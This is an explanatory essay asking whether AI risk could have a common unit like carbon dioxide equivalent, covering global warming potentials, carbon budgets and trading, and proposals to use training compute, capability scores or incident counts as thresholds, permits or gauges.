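# Compute as AI's carbon: does AI risk have a measurable common currency?

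## What would a common currency for AI risk have to do?

Governments count greenhouse gases in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which expresses an amount of any such gas as the mass of carbon dioxide that scientists judge to have the same climate effect. Methane from cattle and carbon dioxide from a power station warm the planet to different degrees and for different lengths of time, but CO2e allows both to be measured in the same unit. Social scientists call this commensuration. The conversion factor is the global warming potential (GWP), which compares the heat a kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen period with the heat a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps.

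Artificial intelligence has no agreed unit of this kind. Worries about it range from fraud and biased hiring software to help with weapons and systems that escape human control. Regulators watch the computing that goes into a system, its test results and reports of things that went wrong. A risk currency would be a single unit that regulators could use to count, add, compare and cap risks from different sources. Whether any of the present measures could become one depends on what the tonne of CO2e does for climate policy and which of its properties make that possible.

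### What governments do with a tonne

With a common unit, a country can add the emissions from a steelworks to those from a dairy herd and report one figure. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires countries to report emissions using global warming potential (GWP) over a hundred years (Climate Analytics, 2022). A government with a single total can also set a target for it, promising to cut it by a given percentage without specifying which industries will make the cuts.

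A total can also be divided into shares. A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping warming below a stated limit with a stated probability. Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an online guide that compares carbon budgets with budgets for AI risk, gives the example of dividing 400 billion tonnes equally among 8 billion people, which comes to 50 tonnes each. If the budget were instead divided according to past emissions, a country that produced 20% of them would get 20% of the budget, which would reward it for having polluted. The two methods give very different answers about what is fair, but people who disagree about them are still arguing over shares of the same quantity.

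The most ambitious use of the tonne is cap-and-trade. A government caps total emissions, issues permits that add up to the cap, and requires each firm to hold a permit for every tonne it emits. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to firms that cannot, so the cuts happen where they cost least.

The European Union opened the largest carbon market of its time in 2005. Christoph recalls in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, that regulators first handed out too many permits and prices crashed. They then tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 blog essay, argues that many trading schemes have so many loopholes that they do little good, and credits most climate progress to a patchwork of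 subsidies, efficiency standards and research grants. Much of that patchwork doesn't rely on permits, but governments still need to measure emissions in tonnes to find out whether it is working.

### Models, compute, scores and incidents

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

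Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to a computer's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor then common in AI data centres. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would keep ten thousand A100s running at full speed for about fifteen weeks. Inference compute is counted separately and grows with every use of the model.

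A capability score is a number that summarises how well a model does on a set of tests, such as the share of programming problems it solves. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Training compute is a cause-side indicator, which measures what goes into producing a risk, while an incident count is an outcome-side indicator, which measures harm that has occurred. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) defines a harm as damage or loss that has already happened and a risk as damage or loss that could still happen. It finds that AI researchers and companies often confuse the two.

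### From cause to harm

Climate scientists place their measures along a chain. Emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which warms the planet, and the warming does damage. A similar chain for AI runs from compute to capability, to deployment and use, and then to harm.

| Link | Climate | AI | Units in use or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Emissions | Training compute | Tonnes of CO2e; FLOP |
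| Resulting state | Concentration of gases | Capability | Parts per million; capability scores |
| Exposure | Warming | Deployment and use | Degrees; numbers of users, where known |
| Outcome | Damage | Harm | Deaths and money; incident counts |

Politicians have worked backwards along the climate chain, from the warming they wanted to avoid to the emissions that factory owners can control. According to DeSmog (2022), a climate news site, the European Union's environment ministers agreed in June 1996 that warming should stay below 2°C, and from that limit they derived a carbon dioxide concentration of 550 parts per million to guide emissions cuts. Each step back required a scientific estimate of how one link in the chain affects the next.

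Choosing where on the chain to measure involves a trade-off. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, observes that quantities further along the chain matter more to policy but are more uncertain, because every step adds a model with its own errors. AI involves much the same trade-off. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts training compute, which can be measured reliably but may be a poor guide to risk, with data on how people use a model after release, which can track risk well but are hard to get. CO2e is at the easily measured end of its chain, and it works there because scientists can estimate in numbers what a tonne does further along.

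The links are looser for AI. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the training task), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect. The link between capabilities and risk depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. Second Thoughts argues that AI harms, like climate harms, all come through a single channel, because growing capability drives misinformation, job losses and loss of control. If so, one measure of capability could in principle cover them all. But a biased hiring tool does harm because of where an employer uses it, even if it isn't especially capable.

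### Six requirements

Each use of the tonne depends on the unit having certain properties. Airlines ration baggage by weight, and the kilogram is an everyday example of a unit with most of the properties a common currency needs.

1. *Measurable before the harm.* A cap can only prevent something if the regulator sees the number in time. The airline weighs a suitcase at check-in, while the passenger can still take things out. For AI this matters most with the worst outcomes: Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, reserve controls in advance for cases such as a catastrophe, where nobody could compensate for the harm afterwards.

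2. *Checkable by outsiders.* Airlines do not take a passenger's word for the weight of a bag. A company or a country that limits itself will want proof that its rivals are doing likewise, and it will want to give proof without giving away secrets. Compute has an advantage here, since the firm that owns the data centre can see how much of it a customer uses without seeing the customer's model or data.

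3. *Additive.* Two ten-kilogram bags load the aircraft as much as one of twenty. Plenty of useful numbers do not behave this way: two rooms at 20°C do not make 40°C. National totals and budgets are sums, so a unit that cannot be added up supports neither.

4. *Fungible.* One unit must do the same thing as any other, whoever produces it and wherever. To the aircraft, a kilogram of books is a kilogram of shoes. Additive units can still fail this: a zoo can count its animals, and the total is correct, but no keeper would swap a tiger for a mouse. Ruhl and Salzman, in *Currencies and the Commodification of Environmental Law*, found that the successful environmental markets trade things like tons of sulphur dioxide or kilos of fish, whereas wetlands and the habitat of endangered species differ by type, time and place. Even tradable pollutants can cause trouble. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory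 Trading*, counts among the problems of these markets the "hot spot", a place where pollution gathers because the local plants have bought permits instead of cutting.

5. *Linked to harm by a known relation.* An airline can calculate what another tonne of load does to take-off distance. It is not enough that more of the unit tends to go with more harm; somebody has to be able to estimate how much more, at least within a range. Otherwise a government that sets a cap cannot say what the cap will buy.

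6. *Hard to game.* Passengers who face a baggage fee put on two coats and a jumper, and the aircraft weighs just as much. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* applies it to AI oversight: people who know how others will assess them work on the measure and neglect the thing it was meant to track.

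A currency can meet these requirements to different degrees, and CO2e does not fully meet them all. For example, the hundred-year period for comparing gases is a convention that governments adopted.

The kilogram works well as a common currency for baggage load, but it doesn't measure fire risk. A suitcase of fireworks may weigh less than a suitcase of books, so airports also scan baggage to detect dangerous items.

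### Filter, gauge and currency

A filter picks out what to inspect. Airport scanners do this, as does the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society. That threshold doesn't measure harm, so two platforms with 25 million users each can't be assumed to pose the same combined risk as one large platform. A filter needs to work early, be easy to apply and be hard to evade. It needs only a rough correlation with danger, because a closer inspection follows.

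A gauge shows how much risk there is. The global average temperature is a gauge of climate change, though no one trades in degrees. A gauge's usefulness depends on how closely it tracks harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, meaning an indirect measure of something hard to measure itself. It describes training compute as a still less direct proxy, too far removed from risk to feed directly into decisions about which risks to accept. Incident counts, which look like the most direct gauge, need a denominator. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that no major regulator has settled how to turn the events that hospitals record into a rate, such as bad outcomes per AI-assisted consultation. Without such a rate, a doubling of incidents might mean that AI has become more dangerous, or only that doctors use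 it twice as much.

A currency is a unit in which a regulator can cap risk and firms can trade it, and it has to meet all six requirements. Legal Planet's *Carbon as Commodity and Currency* (2012) lists the ways carbon is already used like money. Companies buy and sell the right to emit it and pay fees by the tonne. They can offset emissions in one country with reductions in another, and carbon stores value where the rules let them bank permits. Each of these transactions lets somebody emit more because somebody else emits less, which is harmless only if the two amounts are equivalent.

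These jobs are easy to confuse because the same number can appear in all of them. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to pick out models that deserve extra duties, but a model trained with twice that much compute is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Heim and Koessler recommend compute for this filtering role and list six features in its favour. Four match requirements above: it can be known in advance, outsiders can verify it, it is difficult to circumvent, and it tracks risk, if crudely. The other two are that it is easy to measure and that it rises with cost, which spares small firms. Their list does not include additivity or fungibility, which filtering doesn't require but permits do. A good case for compute thresholds can therefore provide almost no support for compute permits.

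### Who thinks AI already has its unit

The question has become practical. In November 2026, Leicht (2026) described a fragile consensus in Washington and San Francisco for "pacing" AI, or choosing how fast it develops, but complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what this would mean in practice. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) answer by proposing that auditors verify how companies use their compute and that a cap limit the share used for research on making models more capable.

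Christoph goes furthest, arguing that AI has "an even better measuring stick" than carbon because data centres already meter, log and bill for compute. Christoph proposes tradable permits for compute, but concedes in the same article that "Compute is not harm". The general idea has been around for a while. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of harms from language models, lists cap-and-trade for FLOP among existing proposals and says it needs pilot schemes.

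An earlier proposal borrowed a target from climate policy but not a market. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) proposed limiting the growth of the largest training runs to 58% a year worldwide, and deliberately gave no reason for the figure so that people with different reasons could unite behind it. Nardo credits the 2°C goal with giving governments a clear aim and a shared idea of success, and a number can do that without being a currency. But unlike a limit on FLOP growth, the 2°C goal specifies what the governments that signed up to it wanted to avoid, which was warming, two links further down the chain than emissions.

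Others doubt that the unit exists. Second Thoughts is sympathetic to the climate comparison, but says that warming is objectively measurable and that AI capabilities, and especially AI risks, are not. A column in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, calls AI "a blank canvas" compared with climate change and nuclear weapons, and suggests that countries may now be competing to define its risks. Burcu Esmer and N. Bugra Ozel, in Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), would start with outcomes, using a standard and independently verified system for tracking harms. Even on the narrower question of thresholds, Bommasani finds researchers split between those who favour compute, those who would avoid it as a poor proxy, and those who would use it only alongside measures closer to risk.

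In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to the search for a common currency. They argue that risk depends on context and is not an objective property of a model, and that supposedly objective measurement reflects human choices about what to name, measure and address. This is true, and it is also true of carbon. Physics narrowed the options, but people still had to choose which gases to count and over how many years to compare them.

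## How was carbon dioxide equivalence constructed?

A gas's CO2e is its mass multiplied by its GWP. If a gas has a GWP of 28, one tonne of it counts as 28 tonnes of CO2e. Scientists can calculate several GWPs for the same gas, so governments had to settle on one.

### The formula

The IPCC's *Climate Change* (1990), the first of the panel's assessments, set out the calculation for one kilogram of each gas, released all at once:

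GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ aₓ Cₓ(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ aᵣ Cᵣ(t) dt

The subscript x stands for the gas in question and r for the reference gas, carbon dioxide. The other terms are:

- C(t) is the amount of the kilogram that remains in the air t years after the release. Chemical reactions destroy methane, which lasts about 12 years on average. Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, because oceans and plants absorb it at very different speeds. About half of a release disappears in the first 50 years, but halving the remainder takes about 250 more.
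- a is the radiative efficiency of the gas, meaning the radiative forcing that each kilogram in the air produces. Radiative forcing is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, in watts per square metre.
- H is the time horizon, the number of years over which the calculation runs.
- The integral sign ∫ adds up the forcing from the moment of release to the horizon.

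The GWP is a ratio of two quantities with the same units, so it has no units. Carbon dioxide has a GWP of 1 at every time horizon.

Methane traps far more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide while it is in the air, but its lifetime is only 12 years. A release does about four-fifths of its heating within 20 years and practically all of it within 100. Carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries, so the ratio of methane's total heating to carbon dioxide's falls as the period measured gets longer.

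| Horizon | Methane's GWP, IPCC 1990 | IPCC 1995 | IPCC 2021 | 1,000 tonnes of methane at the 2021 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 63 | 56 | 81.2 | 81,200 tonnes of CO2e |
| 100 years | 21 | 21 | 27.9 | 27,900 tonnes of CO2e |
| 500 years | 9 | 6.5 | 7.95 | 7,950 tonnes of CO2e |

A company that leaks 1,000 tonnes of methane could therefore correctly report either 81,200 or 7,950 tonnes of CO2e, depending on the time horizon it uses. This tenfold difference is much larger than the effect of three decades of research, which changed the 100-year value by only a third.

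Radiative efficiency also depends on what is already in the air. Carbon dioxide already absorbs so much of the radiation at some wavelengths that each further kilogram adds less forcing than the one before. Many refrigerant gases are so scarce that their forcing rises almost in proportion to their amount. A GWP is therefore valid only for small additions to the atmosphere as it was on a particular date, and it would need updating as the atmosphere changes even if scientists had made no errors.

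### From the Great Lakes to Kyoto

The idea of adding up different pollutants is older than climate policy. In *Material Markets*, a study of how people build markets, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2009) describes an early example. In 1968 J. H. Dales, a Toronto economist thinking about pollution in the Great Lakes, proposed a market in rights to discharge waste. He assumed that somebody could convert different wastes into "equivalent tons", and he did not need to say how.

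Atmospheric scientists developed the ozone depletion potential to compare how much ozone different chemicals destroy, and it became part of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases those chemicals out. According to Skodvin (1999), in *Making climate change negotiable*, a history of the global warming potential, many of the same researchers worked on climate, and two of them introduced a similar index for greenhouse gases in 1988. Lashof and Ahuja (1990), in *Relative contributions of greenhouse gas emissions to global warming*, extended the approach to methane, nitrous oxide and other gases. They noted that gases other than carbon dioxide had caused 43% of the increase in radiative forcing during the 1980s, so a government that wanted to limit warming cheaply needed a way to compare the gases' effects.

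The IPCC published its own version in the same year but stressed that there was "no universally accepted methodology" and that it had chosen a simple approach "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept". It offered time horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as "candidates for discussion" with no special significance. It suggested that a century or more might suit a study of sea level, and a few decades a study of how fast the continents warm.

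They also worked through an example with the emissions of 1990, which included 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 300 million tonnes of methane. At the 100-year values, carbon dioxide accounted for 61% of the total effect and methane for 15%. At the 20-year value, the methane would have counted for nearly three-quarters as much as the carbon dioxide, and at the 500-year value for about a tenth as much.

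After governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, a United Nations secretariat note reviewed the concept for the committee preparing for the convention to take effect. The note was meant to stimulate discussion. Skodvin explains that governments took to the index quickly because the cost of cutting emissions varied between countries and between gases. The United States in particular expected its own cuts to be expensive. Industrial economies depend on energy use that emits carbon dioxide, so a government might refuse to promise cuts in that gas. It could instead promise cuts in "greenhouse gases" and decide later which ones to make, provided somebody supplied the factors for converting between gases.

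In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted limits on their combined emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and several fluorinated gases, added together using the 100-year global warming potential (GWP). In *Historical Overview and Background*, a talk to climate negotiators, Keith Shine recalls that it was the only available measure that the IPCC had assessed. Shine led the IPCC's work on radiative forcing in 1990 and accepts being "partly to blame" for the GWP. He calls the continued use of the 100-year GWP arguably an "accident of birth". He finds no compelling scientific argument for 100 years over the other horizons, and wonders whether the negotiators simply took the middle one.

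### Why treaties freeze the factors

The IPCC revises its GWPs as scientists improve their estimates of gases' lifetimes and radiative efficiencies. Negotiators pick one edition and keep it for years. Kyoto's first round of limits, for 2008 to 2012, used the values from the IPCC's 1995 assessment, and the second round used those from 2007. In 2018 governments agreed to report under the Paris Agreement with the values from the 2013 assessment. The IPCC published new values in 2021.

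Suppose a country emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane a year. With methane at 21, the 1995 value, its total is 92 million tonnes of CO2e. With methane at 28, the 2013 value, the total is 106 million, or 15% more, although its emissions haven't changed. A government that had promised to stay below 95 million tonnes would break its promise because scientists had improved an estimate. Recalculating past years with the new value removes the jump, but the new value still changes how much a cut in each gas counts, which is a problem for firms that have already spent money on cutting one gas rather than another.

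Because the conversion values are kept stable, official totals lag behind the science, by different amounts under different laws. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to phase down a family of refrigerants, uses values from the 2007 assessment. New York state's climate law uses a 20-year horizon, which makes a methane leak count about three times as much as it does in a national report to the United Nations.

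### Equal tonnes, unequal warming

If tonnes of CO2e were fully fungible, it would not matter which gas a country cut. Skodvin describes a test of this by researchers at CICERO, a climate institute in Oslo. They simulated two ways of cutting emissions to about 10% below their 1990 level and then holding them steady. One cut carbon dioxide and the other cut methane and other short-lived gases, but the cuts were identical when measured in CO2e with a 100-year horizon.

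The resulting temperatures differed. Cutting short-lived gases slowed warming at first but left the planet significantly hotter in the long run. Much of the difference appeared only after 2100, the last year covered by the IPCC's temperature scenarios at the time. Skodvin concludes that nobody could know how the Kyoto target would affect the climate until countries had chosen which gases to cut.

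The mismatch follows from the way scientists simplified the problem. The IPCC's *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007) starts from a much more general index:

Index = ∫ [I(with the extra gas) − I(without it)] × g(t) dt

Here I is the impact of climate change at time t, including any benefits, and g(t) is the weight the user gives to impacts at that time. Economists usually make g(t) shrink as t grows, so that later harm counts for less.

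To get from this index to the GWP, the IPCC replaces impact with radiative forcing and assumes that all kinds of forcing affect the climate equally. It keeps the background atmosphere as it is today and considers a single release of one kilogram. It also sets g(t) to 1 up to the horizon and to 0 afterwards, so with a 100-year horizon, heating in year 99 counts in full but heating in year 101 is ignored. *Metrics for Aggregating the Climate Effect of Different Emissions* shows that the GWP is a special case of an index of economic damage, but only if damage is proportional to forcing, which it need not be.

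Critics have attacked each of these simplifications. The IPCC accepts that two sets of emissions with the same GWP-weighted total can lead to different temperatures over time. Only the temperature change added up over the years should be the same, and only under particular assumptions.

Scientists were slow to check how much this mattered. Skodvin cites a 1996 paper by Steven Smith and Tom Wigley, which found potentially serious errors and concluded that "GWPs should not be used for policy analysis". By then the index had been in circulation for six years. Other researchers had been calculating values for more gases, which was interesting work in itself, and governments had come to depend on the results.

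*The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change*, a later critique, goes further, calling the measure "unphysical, unintuitive, arbitrary" and objecting that it ignores how emissions from a source change over time. "Unphysical" seems too strong for a ratio of two physical quantities. The objection about time is harder to answer, since a power station or a herd of cattle emits for decades and the formula counts only a single pulse.

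The unit also leaves out some pollutants that affect the climate. As the GHG Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* explains, substances such as soot and low-level ozone, which break down before they can spread evenly around the world, usually get no GWP because their effect depends on where they are. In 1990 the IPCC did estimate a value for nitrogen oxides, which come from engines and power stations. It gave them 40 over a hundred years because they help to form ozone, but warned that they also reduce warming by speeding up the destruction of methane.

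### Three alternatives

The global temperature-change potential (GTP) keeps the single release of one kilogram but compares temperatures at the horizon:

GTP(H) = ΔTₓ(H) ÷ ΔTᵣ(H)

ΔT(H) is the change in the world's average surface temperature H years after the release. The GWP adds up the heating over the whole period, whereas the GTP measures only the warming at the end of it. After 100 years, most of the warming from methane has faded. In the IPCC's 2013 assessment, methane had a 100-year GWP of 28 and a 100-year GTP of 4, so switching would have cut 1,000 tonnes of methane from 28,000 tonnes of CO2e to 4,000. The GTP is closer to what the Paris Agreement aims to limit. But scientists need a model of how the oceans take up heat to calculate it, which adds uncertainty, and somebody still has to choose the horizon.

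GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") treats a permanent increase in the rate of methane emissions as a one-off release of carbon dioxide, because the two have similar effects. If a herd of cattle emits methane at a steady rate, old methane breaks down about as fast as new methane arrives, and the amount in the air levels off, whereas carbon dioxide from a steady source keeps accumulating. In the simplest version of GWP*, an increase of one tonne of methane a year counts as a single release of GWP × H tonnes of carbon dioxide, where H is the time horizon in years. With the 2021 GWP value and a 100-year horizon, that is 27.9 × 100, or 2,790 tonnes.

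Under the ordinary GWP, a herd that has emitted 1,000 tonnes of methane a year for decades adds 27,900 tonnes of CO2e to its country's total every year. The simplest version of GWP* adds nothing while the herd's emissions stay constant, subtracts 279,000 tonnes if the farmer permanently cuts them by a tenth, and adds 2.79 million tonnes for a new herd of the same size. Later versions partly count steady emissions, because the climate is still responding to past increases.

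Scientists behind GWP* argued in Carbon Brief that it would bring national commitments closer to long-term temperature goals. It describes warming better, but using it to share out responsibility is much more disputed, because a country with a large, stable herd looks almost blameless while a poorer country whose herd is growing does not. Farming lobbies therefore have an interest in which metric is used. Forty-two scientists signed a statement warning that some uses of GWP* would let major methane emitters carry on as before. Cusworth, Brice and colleagues, in *When you wish upon a (GWP) star*, describe environmental metrics as "performative", meaning that they alter the activities they are supposed to measure.

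Separate baskets would need no conversion factor between short-lived and long-lived gases. Governments would set one limit for carbon dioxide and another for methane, and could not use a cut in one to offset an increase in the other. Skodvin points out that cuts in short-lived gases slow warming, while cuts in long-lived gases reduce how far it eventually goes. A government might want to aim at one or the other, and the single basket gave up that distinction. Some researchers had proposed holding methane cuts in reserve as an "emergency brake" in case warming turned out worse than expected.

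The drawback is that countries would have to negotiate several limits and would lose the freedom to make whichever cuts were cheapest. Separate limits are still workable. Countries already report each gas separately to the United Nations. According to a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, the European Union chose to keep its carbon market simple when it opened by covering only carbon dioxide, so traders didn't need to know what methane was worth.

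### The case for a rough unit

Defenders of the GWP rarely claim that it is accurate. In 2007 the IPCC argued that nobody had settled, scientifically, economically or politically, which time horizon was right for judging dangerous climate change, and that until this was settled, the GWP's faults gave no guidance on how to replace it. The panel also judged that a policy covering several gases through GWPs was very likely to be better than one covering carbon dioxide alone. In its chapter on long-term emissions cuts, it conceded that GWPs may not lead to the cheapest way of stabilising the climate, but called them a practical choice because trading between gases requires an exchange rate (IPCC, 2007).

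Shine says that the 100-year GWP made a multi-gas policy possible and that replacing it would have drawbacks. Shine also suggests that scientists and policymakers may have become too satisfied with it to look hard for alternatives. Skodvin is more critical but still thinks the problem could not have been negotiated without a single basket of gases.

This is a good argument for having had a common unit in 1997, but it doesn't show that 100 years was a better choice than 50. The argument has also weakened since then. Shine observes that Kyoto had no specific climate target, so it was hard to judge whether the GWP suited it. The Paris Agreement has a temperature goal, which makes it harder to defend a unit that can hide differences in temperature.

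The harm from these errors depends on which gases people cut. Skodvin expected serious trouble only if countries systematically chose short-lived gases over carbon dioxide, and thought that unlikely. An internal trading scheme at the oil company BP shows why they might. MacKenzie recounts that the scheme counted a tonne of methane as twenty tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the reductions, especially early on, came from methane, because it was fairly easy to stop releasing and burning off natural gas. BP met its target nine years early and calculated that it had gained $650 million, mostly from saving energy and selling the gas. The methane cuts were worthwhile but no substitute for cutting carbon dioxide.

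### How the gases were "made the same"

*Making things the same* (MacKenzie, 2009) describes two tasks that carbon markets required: converting gases into carbon dioxide equivalents and recording emission rights in company accounts. Accountants struggled to find a standard way to do the second.

*Commodification and resistance in carbon markets and the CDM* (Descheneau, 2011) quotes the central passage of MacKenzie's argument. MacKenzie argues that a market in several gases depends on "black boxed" science, or results people use without examining how scientists reached them. The GWPs serve as exchange rates between the gases, but they "cannot be read directly off nature". His evidence is HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, whose GWP has a wide margin of error and has changed between estimates. Traders can treat the figure as fixed because they accept the IPCC's authority, which MacKenzie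 calls a "social" factor.

MacKenzie does not mean that the numbers are invented. A company that buys a methane credit can't measure how long methane lasts in the air, and buyer and seller might never agree on a price if each used their own estimate, so the IPCC gives them one table to use. Its scientists called the values preliminary in 1990, but seven years later governments wrote the same kind of values into a treaty. Skodvin remarks that policymakers who badly need a piece of knowledge soon lose interest in its caveats.

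MacKenzie calls for a "politics of market design" that would make carbon markets better at cutting emissions, rather than dismissing them as a sham. People designed the conversion, so people can argue about the design. In *Measure for measure?*, which is also about emissions markets, Cooper (2015) asks under what social, political and scientific conditions people agree on a measurement. For greenhouse gases, the conditions included an international scientific panel, a precedent in the ozone treaty and governments that wanted a deal.

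### Physics and choice

Physics supplied the gases' radiative efficiencies, the rates at which they leave the air, and the reactions between them. Scientists still argue about these, but better measurements can settle the arguments. Physics also supplied a common measure, since methane and carbon dioxide both change the Earth's energy balance and scientists can express both changes in watts per square metre. A similar unit for AI would require a quantity that is affected by both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps to make weapons.

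Besides the list of gases and the time horizon, people chose which effect to compare and which edition of the values to use. They chose carbon dioxide as the reference because it worried them most, although the 1990 assessment noted that its complicated lifetime made it less than ideal. No measurement can show that the year 2100 matters more than the year 2040, yet the choice of horizon can substantially change a country's calculated emissions. When Skodvin and a colleague recalculated New Zealand's total with a horizon of 500 years instead of 20, it fell by 70%, although the amount of each gas emitted was the same.

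## How are tonnes of carbon tied to warming and damage?

Governments need a time horizon only to compare one gas with another. For carbon dioxide alone, climate scientists have found that the warming it causes is nearly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. Whether they emitted a tonne in 1960 or 2020 makes little difference. This lets scientists convert a temperature limit into a limit on total tonnes emitted.

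### Warming per tonne

The ratio is called the transient climate response to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, or TCRE:

TCRE = warming caused by carbon dioxide ÷ cumulative carbon dioxide emissions

In its sixth assessment, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which by the best estimate caused about 1.1°C of warming (likely range 0.6°C to 1.5°C).

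The same arithmetic works for a single source. A coal power station that emits 10 million tonnes a year for 40 years emits 0.4 billion tonnes in total, which warms the planet by about 0.0002°C. That change is too small for a thermometer to detect, but a regulator can calculate it and add it to the effect of every other power station.

The relation is surprisingly close to a straight line. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, which on its own would make the line flatten out. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans become less able to absorb carbon and heat, so more of each new tonne stays in the air and more of the heat it traps stays near the surface. *The Origin and Limits of the Near Proportionality* attributes the nearly constant ratio to this offset, for emissions up to 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon. That equals about 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon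 dioxide, or three times what people had emitted by 2019.

A similar offset explains why the date of an emission matters little. After a release, oceans and plants slowly remove carbon dioxide from the air, which reduces the heating. Meanwhile, the deep ocean warms and draws less heat from the surface. The two effects roughly cancel, so the warming from a release levels off within a decade or so and then lasts for centuries.

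Scientists still disagree about why the effects cancel so closely. In detailed climate models, the ocean takes up heat and carbon at rates that diverge over time, and carbon uptake by land plants also has an effect, yet the ratio of warming to emissions hardly changes. The straight-line relationship is therefore dependable, but no simple law explains it, and it may not hold in all conditions. The IPCC notes that evidence is limited for applying it when people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

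Cumulative emissions determine the warming, so halving annual emissions only slows the rise in temperature. The temperature stops rising when net emissions reach zero.

### Working out a budget

A carbon budget is mostly this ratio turned upside down:

Remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future warming from other pollutants) ÷ TCRE − recent emissions − allowance for feedbacks

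Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, update the IPCC's main figures every year. For a limit of 1.5°C above the average for 1850–1900, their calculation runs as follows:

1. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over the decade 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C.
2. Gases and particles other than carbon dioxide will probably add another 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
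3. Dividing 0.16 by 0.45 and multiplying by 1,000 gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade.
4. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks use up about 7 billion more.

This leaves roughly 140 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the inputs above. The full method also allows for further warming after emissions stop, but the central calculation sets this to zero.

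A budget also needs a probability, because nobody knows the TCRE exactly. If it is at the high end of its range, each tonne warms the planet more and fewer tonnes are left. The table shows how many billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide people could still emit from the start of 2026.

| Limit | 33% chance of staying below | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7°C | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
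| 2°C | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The world emits about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. At that rate, the carbon budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C would last about three years, and the one for 2°C about 25 years. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget is less than a quarter as large as for a 50% chance. Physics determines the budget for each temperature limit and probability, but people have to decide which probability to aim for.

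The probabilities in the table reflect only uncertainty about the TCRE. Forster and colleagues' central figures assume that between 2020 and 2050 countries cut methane by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Depending on the actual cuts, a budget could be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the entire budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

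Scientists also revise the budget as they learn more. The IPCC's budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, and it has shrunk by 370 billion in six years. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that. Roughly another 100 billion comes from better estimates of aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming until countries clean up their air.

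Some revisions go the other way. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) reports that the 1.5°C budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes after a year in which people emitted 42 billion. Estimated warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the emissions. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the budget at 150 billion tonnes. The two estimates differ by only about half a year of emissions, but at the current rate the whole budget would last just three or four years.

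The limit still matters after the budget runs out. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the United Nations' environment agency now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable. To bring the temperature back down, people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Forster and colleagues think removing a tonne would cool the planet by about as much as emitting one warms it, provided the overshoot is small. In some models, this symmetry weakens for larger overshoots.

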